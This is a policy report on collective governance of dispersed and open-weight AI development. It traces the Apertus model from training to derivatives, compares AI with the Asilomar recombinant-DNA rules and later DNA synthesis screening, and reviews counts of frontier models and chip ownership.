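# Bringing decentralised AI development, including open-source work, under collective governance

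## What is dispersed in AI development, and what shared rules would cover

Developers make an artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind today's chatbots by choosing a design, feeding it a great deal of text, and letting a training procedure set its internal numbers. Nobody directs this work as a whole. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models and keep most of them on their own machines. Others, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, publish finished models for anyone to download, and thousands of firms, universities and hobbyists then alter those models and publish the results.

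Under collective governance, the parties would set and enforce rules jointly, so no developer would decide alone what to build or release. Current practice is some way from this. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from an expert meeting held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observed that a relatively small number of for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models and had weighed the reasons largely in private.

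How much shared rules could cover depends on where the work is dispersed, which varies greatly between stages of development. Apertus, a Swiss family of language models, is a convenient example to follow through these stages because its developers have published nearly everything about how they made it. It is not a leading model, and public institutions rather than investors funded it.

### One model, from chips to copies

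Computing power, the first stage of AI development, is the least dispersed, because it requires money, electricity and access to chips that very few companies make. The two Swiss federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on the centre's Alps machine, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 processors. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that training ran on up to 4,096 of them at once.

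The next step is initial training, or pretraining. The training program shows the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict the next token, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers also called parameters, to make the correct token more likely. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The main run took around 6 million processor-hours, and the team estimated that repeating it would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. Around a hundred people at ten institutions contributed. Even among organisations that publish their models, few do pretraining. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 mainline open language models, the ones on which the rest of the open ecosystem builds, and its regional breakdown lists two dozen makers.

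The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Roughly one multiplication and one addition take place when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations when the training program works out the correction. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces a small example from the European Commission, in which a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens requires 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For the larger Apertus, the rule gives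 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eighty times as much and within about 7 per cent of the team's own estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴.

In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only some of the weights are used for any given token, so N should count only the active weights. For example, a table in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens works out to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total number of weights would overstate that figure about thirtyfold.

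A model fresh from initial training continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set, changes that. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a stage that trained the version that appeared in October 2026 on some 3.7 million worked examples, of which only about 16,000 teach the model to refuse. Later stages rewarded answers that a checker could verify, and then answers that a judge preferred. The number of actors starts to grow at fine-tuning, because an outsider who holds a model's weights can do it with a data set and some chips. For a small model, a single graphics card can be enough.

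People who use a model also need software to load the weights onto chips, pass text in and out, and let the model call a search engine or run code. Much of this software is openly shared. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, develops a widely used library called Transformers, and Meta contributes to another called PyTorch, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). The Apertus team built its training code on a package from Nvidia. A month before the release of Apertus 1.5, roughly 50 engineers and experts from 15 outside organisations tried out the weights, and their findings led to versions of the model for several kinds of serving software. Anybody with a laptop and some skill can contribute at this stage. The number of AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from a million in 2020 to over 5 million in late 2025, according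 to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which cites Stanford's AI Index.

One organisation can publish a model with a single upload. The weights of the larger Apertus model, without the data needed only to resume training, occupy about 132 gigabytes, so the product of those millions of processor-hours fits on a portable drive. The team put it on Hugging Face's site behind a gate that records each downloader's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025.

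Derivative models, which other people make by altering a published one, are also dispersed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees through 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantisations, copies that store each weight less precisely so that the model runs on a smaller machine. Only two of the eighteen had offspring of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes the people who do this work as a new layer of intermediaries between the makers of base models and the users.

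Counts of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, the most popular family, are very large but uncertain. Constellation Research, citing a Hugging Face report of August 2026, gives 151,448 derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones each day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of over 300,000. Much of the variation in such counts comes from how derivatives are defined. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 by one method and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

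The common description of AI development as decentralised is accurate for adaptation, tools and republication, but mostly wrong for chips and initial training. Tens of thousands of people can change a model that perhaps only a few dozen organisations could have made.

### Open weights and open source

The terms "open-weight" and "open-source" are often confused. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and training code are public. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Most models called open are only open-weight, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out, and their makers often reveal little about the training data beyond the number of tokens. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, is one of the exceptions. It also publishes training data, evaluations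 and snapshots of the weights taken partway through training. Xu and colleagues add values to the list of things to publish, meaning a charter of the principles that guide the model's fine-tuning.

In practice there are many intermediate cases. The OECD's *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum on which developers can open or restrict code, documentation, data and weights separately. The trend has been towards less disclosure. Longpre and colleagues studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025. In 2025, downloads of open-weight models also exceeded those of open-source models for the first time.

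For governance, the distinction matters mainly for inspection. An outside examiner with the data and code can look for the origin of a bad behaviour, while one with only the weights can test and alter the model but has to guess how it came to behave that way. Even full disclosure has limits, since, as Bateman and colleagues note, nobody can yet read an AI model as one reads ordinary source code. The distinction matters much less for the spread of dangerous abilities. The weights are enough to run and fine-tune a model, so it can spread just as widely if its maker discloses nothing else.

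### What a rule can take hold of

A shared rule needs something to act on, and the candidates are the developer, the published model and the user.

A rule on developers works before release, while one organisation still holds the weights and can decide not to publish. It might require tests. The Apertus team made a version of each release candidate with the tendency to refuse removed, and gave outside evaluators access to it so that refusals would not hide the model's abilities. A single risk could block the release if it was serious and likely enough.

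So many people modify models that it is hard to say who counts as a developer. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that under EU guidelines, someone who significantly modifies a model can take on a provider's duties. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. By a rule-of-thumb estimate, the 2 trillion additional tokens that taught the larger Apertus model to handle images and sound used about 13 per cent of the compute of the original run, so an outside group doing that work would probably have stayed below the threshold.

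Rules on the published model include licences, conditions of download and safeguards that developers train into the weights. These often don't carry over to derivative models. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to derivative, sometimes against the terms of the original, and that documentation gets shorter. Xu and colleagues say that others can fine-tune safeguards away. They say the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is the model's limited capability, but stronger models would not have that defence.

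A rule on published models also needs a baseline for judging risk. Many specialists favour assessing marginal risk, meaning how much danger a release adds to what people can already do with search engines or existing models. The OECD warns that if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, tolerance for harm can gradually rise without anyone deciding that it should.

Users are the last group that shared rules might cover. When people reach a model through a company's service, the company can in principle watch for abuse and cut off an account. When they run the weights on their own hardware, nobody can check whether they follow an acceptable-use policy, and authorities can usually enforce the law only after some harm has come to light. The danger is unmanaged proliferation, in which a dangerous capability spreads to holders whom nobody has screened or recorded, and whom nobody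 can call on to stop. A capability could also spread widely among holders who are on record and answerable, but that would not count as unmanaged.

### The tension, and three questions

As long as many groups hold capable models, no single company or state can decide who may use them and for what. But once copies of a model are widely held and cannot be recalled, there is also no single point at which anyone could stop it. Because both effects come from the same dispersal, it is hard to keep the first without the second.

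In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez complain that the debate has settled into two camps. One would leave frontier models to a few laboratories for the sake of safety, and the other suspects that talk of danger is a way to shut out competitors. Asawa and Gonzalez take both worries seriously. They propose well-funded public-interest institutions that would do frontier research and share knowledge without always releasing model weights. They reject the obvious compromise of publishing only weaker models because it would avoid the danger but leave power with the same few laboratories.

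Dispersal checks power less than the number of derivatives suggests, because a fine-tuned version of Qwen is still mostly the original model. The Open Source Initiative makes the related point that when a maker withholds data and code, its design decisions become everyone else's defaults. Losing a point at which models can be stopped does harm only if somebody publishes a model that needed stopping. In 2024 Bateman and colleagues knew of no compelling evidence that a major AI company had released an open model it clearly should not have. They called that judgement tentative, and models have become far more capable since.

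Whether collective governance is feasible turns on three questions, and the evidence for each is of a different sort.

AI development is more dispersed than biotechnology, where scientists brought a powerful new technique under shared rules in the 1970s. Historical evidence can show that such rules were possible once, and under what conditions. Counts of developers, models and chips help show whether those conditions hold now, but download figures are a rough guide. Lambert and Brand warn that automated systems inflate them, while a large private deployment may appear as one download. Engineering trials can show whether scattered owners of computers are able to train a model together, but not whether they will.

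Working out how authorities can identify the large laboratories and bring them under oversight partly requires analysing which measure would cover the right organisations and how easily they could evade it. The legal record establishes which duties exist on paper.

The hardest question is how to organise open-source refinement so that dangerous capabilities do not spread unchecked. Experiments can measure how much effort it takes to strip a safeguard from a particular model. Case reports can prove that a kind of misuse has happened, but they seldom show how often. Trial schemes give some idea of whether volunteers will accept rules when they could work elsewhere. The text of an agreement between laboratories or states is evidence of what the parties were willing to promise.

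## The historical case: how genetic engineering came under shared rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The product, recombinant DNA, became the basis of genetic engineering. Within about four years of making the first such molecule, biologists had paused some of their own experiments and met to agree on precautions, and the main American funder of the work had turned those precautions into rules. The episode is known as Asilomar, after the Californian conference centre where they met. People who want shared rules for AI often cite it as proof that researchers can restrain themselves.

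### From one experiment to a voluntary pause

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and several colleagues joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the hybrid into live bacteria next. While the work was still in progress, Robert Pollack, a scientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, had heard of the plan from one of Berg's students and had telephoned Berg to say how dangerous it was. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and then shelved the experiment. Grace (2015) tells this story in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on risks from AI. Grace interviewed Berg, the biologist David Baltimore, who helped organise the conference, and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who did not attend it.

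Scientists in Europe also discussed the hazards of genetic engineering early on. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes Berg and about eighty others talking about them over beer until midnight at a summer school in Sicily in 1971.

The question became urgent once the technique was easy to use. Berg's first experiments had required many enzymes and considerable skill. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference about a simpler method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Berg told Grace that a high school could have done it with materials from commercial suppliers. The scientists at the conference voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences and, by a smaller majority, to publish the letter. The academy gave the problem to a committee led by Berg. Meanwhile, laboratories were asking for plasmids,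 the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to join its members in putting off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American work in the field, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The members admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that the pause would mean losing some worthwhile science.

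Nobody enforced the pause, and many scientists protested, but both Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* report that everyone observed it. The evidence for this includes Berg's own later account.

### The Asilomar meeting and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar for four days in February 1975, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that three working groups had reviewed the hazards beforehand, one for plasmids, one for animal viruses and one for the DNA of higher organisms. For three days Berg saw no consensus forming. On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed anyone. Berg recalled that some of the audience "blanched". The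 organisers had meant to avoid a vote the next day because they expected to lose it. When one of them, Sydney Brenner, asked for a show of hands anyway, no more than five or six people opposed any part of the draft.

They had agreed to match precautions to risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

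- **Minimal risk:** laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection.
- **Low risk:** no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for any step that throws droplets into the air.
- **Moderate risk:** gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and rooms at negative pressure so that air flows in rather than out.
- **High risk:** airlocks, a change of clothes, a shower on leaving, and treatment of all air and waste.

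A scientist could look up an experiment and find its risk level. Moving genes between bacteria that already swap them in nature counted as minimal risk. If the species did not normally exchange genes, the work needed at least the low-risk precautions. Work with DNA from warm-blooded animals needed the moderate-risk precautions, because that DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The organisers wanted scientists to hold off on some work for the time being, including cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

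The second line of defence was biological. Participants realised they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They agreed to give improved strains freely to anyone who wanted them, so in this case, at least, sharing materials openly was a safety measure.

The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment. EK3 required them to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee oversaw the system, while university committees did much of the routine checking of projects.

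Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. Grace reports that its council banned the research for a time and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. (According to the National Library of Medicine's history, no federal, state or local control became law, but this seems to overlook Cambridge.) Elsewhere, the scientists kept control of the rules and soon relaxed them. The experiments did no serious harm, the NIH revised its guidelines nearly 30 times, and by 1995 good high schools were teaching the technique.

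### Why the rules held

The usual explanation for compliance is that the NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the guidelines, and few academic biologists could do without it. This explains most of the compliance after 1976, but not the earlier pause, which held for months before any funder attached conditions to it. Nor does it explain compliance in industry. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, but Baltimore told Grace that all of them complied. Grace attributes this to social pressure in one passage and to commercial incentives in another. Both are plausible, and the interviews don't show which mattered more.

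The profession was small, and its leading members were the ones asking for restraint. Three of the five organisers won Nobel prizes. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the field's small size made voluntary agreement easier. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the simpler method together, also signed the 1974 letter, so they were holding back their own work as well as other people's.

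Fear helped too. Dworkin's talk had raised the prospect of lawsuits, and many scientists thought Congress would write the rules if they did not.

Genetic engineering probably came under shared rules more because the hazard had a location than because the work needed physical materials. A dangerous bacterium has to grow in a flask, in a building that a university owns, and most of the precautions were about flasks and buildings. Requests for plasmids did show Berg's committee who was planning what, but a determined biochemist could buy the other ingredients.

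Finally, compliance was less of a burden than many had feared. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the letter and soon regretted it. He later complained of a delay of a couple of years, which is a serious but bearable setback for a scientist.

### Where the popular story goes wrong

Grace checked and found fault with most of the popular account, in which far-sighted scientists spotted a danger, agreed on what to do and averted it.

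The new methods surprised the scientists, and they worried about experiments that somebody could do that month. Baltimore said they spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

They also did not avert a disaster, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Experts still disagree on whether the scientists of 1975 should have known this. Nobody learned whether the precautions would have worked against a real threat. They might not have, because the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their makers believed. Grace was also unsure whether the participants would have stopped a large part of their science if it had looked seriously risky. A significant minority held that nobody should ever constrain science, and Berg and Pollack noticed that people tended to see danger in other people's experiments but not in their own.

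Participants disagreed more than the vote suggests. Cohen thought the meeting had become "a sort of witch hunt" in which people were afraid to speak, and voted against the organisers' statement along with Watson and another Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg. The organisers edited the statement after the vote, and some participants disliked the changes.

Asilomar clearly improved everyday safety. The new technique had attracted biochemists with no training in handling microbes, and Berg remembered that experienced colleagues were horrified that students poured gallons of live culture down the drain. The guidelines forced such people to learn safe handling, which would have been worthwhile even if nobody had ever recombined DNA.

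There are two reasons for caution about the study. Berg and Baltimore organised the conference, so they had reason to remember it kindly, and MIRI noted on publication that nobody had independently checked the conclusions. But most of the findings make the conference look less impressive than its legend, which would be surprising if the organisers' memories had shaped them.

### Biotechnology and AI, factor by factor

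The table compares the conditions biologists faced in the 1970s with those in AI today. The effect of a condition often differs between initially training a large model and later adapting it.

| Factor | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | AI today | Effect on AI's dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Enzymes, plasmids and live bacteria | Thousands of advanced chips to train a large model; a downloaded file and sometimes a single graphics card to adapt one | Concentrates training, disperses adaptation |
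| Premises | A laboratory, with special rooms for the riskiest work | A data centre for training; a desk for small adaptations | Concentrates training, disperses adaptation |
| Funding | Mostly one public agency | Mostly private investment for the largest models; very little money needed to adapt one | Leaves no common funder to set conditions |
| Training of staff | Considerable until 1973, then within reach of most biochemists | Considerable for large models; modest for fine-tuning with public tools | Lets outsiders join in |
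| Cost of copying | Bacteria multiply, but somebody has to keep them alive and send them | Almost nothing, and each copy is exact | Disperses finished models very widely |
| Employers | Universities and public institutes | Competing companies at the top; firms, universities and unaffiliated individuals elsewhere | Removes the shared professional setting |
| Speed | Two years from the letter to the guidelines | Roughly 200 new derivatives of one model family a day | Lets models spread before rules are ready |

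The row on copying is the most important. Berg told Grace that one reason to worry about recombinant organisms was that nobody could take back a release: "You can't make a local change." Published weights can't be taken back either. Asilomar's method was to keep dangerous organisms inside laboratories, with walls and airlocks in proportion to the danger. The nearest AI equivalent to a P4 laboratory is a company that keeps the weights on its own guarded machines. This kind of containment could work before a model's weights are published but would be useless afterwards.

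Most leading AI developers don't rely on grants that a government could withhold, though the Swiss public institutions behind Apertus are an exception. For the others, a government would have to use something else they need as leverage, such as chips or customers.

However, perhaps a few dozen organisations can train a large AI model from scratch, whereas by Berg's account nearly any competent laboratory could make recombinant DNA by 1974. On numbers alone, a conference like Asilomar should be easier to arrange for these AI developers than the original was for biologists.

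AI developers face much less favourable circumstances. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out that scientists in the 1970s collaborated across universities, while most AI developers work for private companies that guard their methods from one another. In a 2008 article quoted at length in Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), Berg advised publicly funded scientists to agree on rules with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Biotechnology companies behaved well, which suggests that Berg may have been too pessimistic, but they were following existing rules for a hazard that was shrinking. Leading AI companies would have to write the rules while competing over the technology those rules are meant to restrain.

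In 2015 Grace could fairly say that AI researchers, unlike Berg and his colleagues, rarely led the efforts to deal with their field's risks. That contrast is now out of date. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### What Asilomar left out, and the 2017 imitation

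Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique in weapons. Both were already well known. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, shows that the press was already widely discussing human genetic engineering. One working group still included a warning about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

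Critics think this reflects more than a crowded agenda. Blue and Hogan, drawing on the scholar Ben Hurlbut, argue that Asilomar let the people who stood to gain from a technology decide which of its risks the public should discuss. Biologists are the natural experts on how to contain bacteria, but on the question of what genetic engineering is for, they are a small interested party. Blue and Hogan add that when many of the original organisers met again in 2000, joined by ethicists, historians and officials, the participants agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited the times. Opinion had polarised, and commercial interests had undermined the scientists' claim to be neutral.

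Berg and Baltimore told Grace almost the opposite. They thought the meeting had succeeded because it kept to technical matters, and Grace notes that a similar attempt on stem-cell research failed because the dispute was not scientific. I think at least one side must be at least partly right.

A narrow agenda probably did make agreement possible, by setting aside harder questions without making anyone responsible for them. For AI, those questions include who should hold the power that capable models bring, which cannot be settled by a table of containment levels.

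In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, reused the Asilomar name and venue for a meeting on AI. The AI researchers, entrepreneurs and others it invited drew up 23 voluntary principles, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed. Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague. One calls for a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, for instance, without defining what would count as one. No funder enforced the principles, and they gave developers no guidance as specific as the 1975 statement's rules on which cabinet biologists should use for which experiment.

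In March 2023 the institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, but the Harvard International Review observes that development appeared to speed up. One signer, Elon Musk, went on to start an AI company. The eleven signers of the 1974 letter had promised not to do two specified kinds of experiment, whereas most of the 2023 signers had no large training run to stop.

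Blue and Hogan also attack the institute's concern with the distant future and superhuman AI, which they see as a distraction from present harms. This criticism has held up less well, because some of the dangers Blue and Hogan treated as speculative now concern biosecurity officials, but their objection to who sets the agenda does not depend on it.

### When biotechnology dispersed

Church told Grace that the people at Asilomar should have been thinking about deliberate misuse. The subject came up again in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. By then scientists no longer needed to ask a colleague for a plasmid, because companies made DNA to order and posted it.

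The response was screening, in which a supplier compares each order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily. The US government did not announce a framework making the use of screening suppliers a condition of federal life-science funding until 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 then required that framework to be revised.

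The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system. Federal grantees will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that a government institute has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory and must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

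All of this still depends on grant funding. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from a supplier that does no screening, and suppliers that do screen must compete with it on price. In 1976 a rule for grant-holders covered nearly everyone in the field. Half a century later the American government still relies on grant conditions, but they no longer cover part of the field.

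Two bills in Congress would close the gap. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee. Industry leaders also support mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signers of a letter supporting it, together with leaders of the American companies that make the DNA. Companies that already pay for screening have an interest in making their rivals pay too, but that interest coincides with the public's.

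Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to parallel screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. Australian import permits did not require screening as of May 2026, according to a campaigners' press release, *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The campaigners argue that AI has made expert knowledge of pathogens much easier to get, which leaves access to the physical DNA as the remaining point of control.

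Screening DNA orders gives suppliers repeated chances to refuse, because anyone who wants more DNA has to place another order. No rule on published model weights can have this advantage, since someone who has downloaded a model never needs to ask for it again. Chips and rented computing time are closer to synthetic DNA than weights are, because developers who want to train something larger generally have to go back for more.

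### How far one case goes

Grace describes Asilomar as a single data point, and it is an unusual one. Public money, a small profession, eminent leaders, fear of lawsuits and a hazard held in laboratory flasks were all present, so it is impossible to tell from the case which of them a similar effort could do without. The pause is the most informative part because it held without the threat of lost grants. This suggests that respected researchers can bring about a short halt to a few named experiments if they stop their own first.

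The biologists' example is poor evidence for anything longer. Each year of harmless experiments made their rules looser and easier to keep, whereas rules for AI may have to hold while models grow more capable and the rewards for breaking the rules increase. DNA synthesis is the closer precedent because it has many buyers, commercial suppliers and a danger that has grown. Twenty-four years after the poliovirus experiment, American screening rules still apply only where there is federal funding.

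## Counts of developers, models and chips

A government that wants gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders can at least list those companies, but it is less obvious who should be on a list for AI. The first researchers to try, in 2017, looked for groups that said they were building general AI. Later researchers mostly count large models, chips and the modified copies of models that people upload, and how dispersed the work appears depends heavily on which of these they count.

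### The project surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) sought to cover every active project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and found 45. Most published their code, and almost all were in the United States or an allied country. A follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72 projects in 37 countries.

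For the second survey, the researchers read the field's journal and conference proceedings, searched Google, Google Scholar, GitHub and the company database Crunchbase, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first. About half of the 72 projects published their code. Almost half were in the United States and five were in China. Twenty worked in more than one country.

Most of the apparent growth came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the wider search to 2017 and found 70 active projects, so the first survey had missed more than a third of them. Only 15 projects were new in 2020. The researchers called even the count of 72 a lower bound, because they had relied on public information and searched mainly in English.

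The surveys are now mostly useful as history and as a warning that a project's stated ambition is a poor guide to its importance. The largest project had more than a hundred times as many staff as the smallest, but each was counted as one project. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne that played no real part in the rise of today's leading models. Anthropic did not exist yet. Fitzgerald and colleagues drew two conclusions that have held up. They thought policymakers might do best to concentrate on the larger projects, and they saw that open code put the work within reach of anyone in the world.

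Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute founded in 2021, now does most of the counting. It keeps public databases of AI models, computer clusters, chip sales, chip owners and chip users. The databases track things that leave physical or financial traces, so the counts no longer depend on developers' stated goals.

### Models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP among recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top scorers on public benchmarks, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. By mid-2025 it had listed 33, plus another 22 that were probably below the threshold but that it could not rule out. It did not count fine-tuned versions separately. Twelve companies had made the 33 models, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19 of them.

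Many of the compute figures are rough. Epoch could calculate compute from the number of parameters and training tokens when a developer had published both. Otherwise, it often estimated compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put DeepSeek-V2, for instance, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure and are on the list because of their performance and their developers' resources.

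Only two models on that list had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median forecast of 10 notable models above that level by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure ranged from 61 with pessimistic assumptions about investment to 528 with optimistic ones. The paper estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year by multiplying expected spending on hardware by the computation each dollar buys and the length of a run. It then assumed that other models would fall below the largest one in roughly the pattern they had followed since 2010.

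In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) similarly forecast, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, and that number would hardly grow even as the totals above the fixed thresholds rose.

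These forecasts may already be too high for the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and large laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its figures may not apply to them, but nobody outside those companies can check.

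The leading open-weight models took even less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, three Chinese models from the winter of 2025–26, each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Apertus took more than any of them and is much less capable, which is one reason to doubt that a compute threshold picks out the right models.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

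Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. On this measure, it estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

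No public register of chip owners exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the sales that Nvidia and other chip companies report, then divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. Epoch acknowledges that a significant minority of the chips belong to owners in a catch-all "Other" category and that the data do not cover where the chips are. It also notes that chips enter the count when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

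The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Epoch doubts that enough chips are smuggled to significantly narrow the gap with the American companies, which would take millions.

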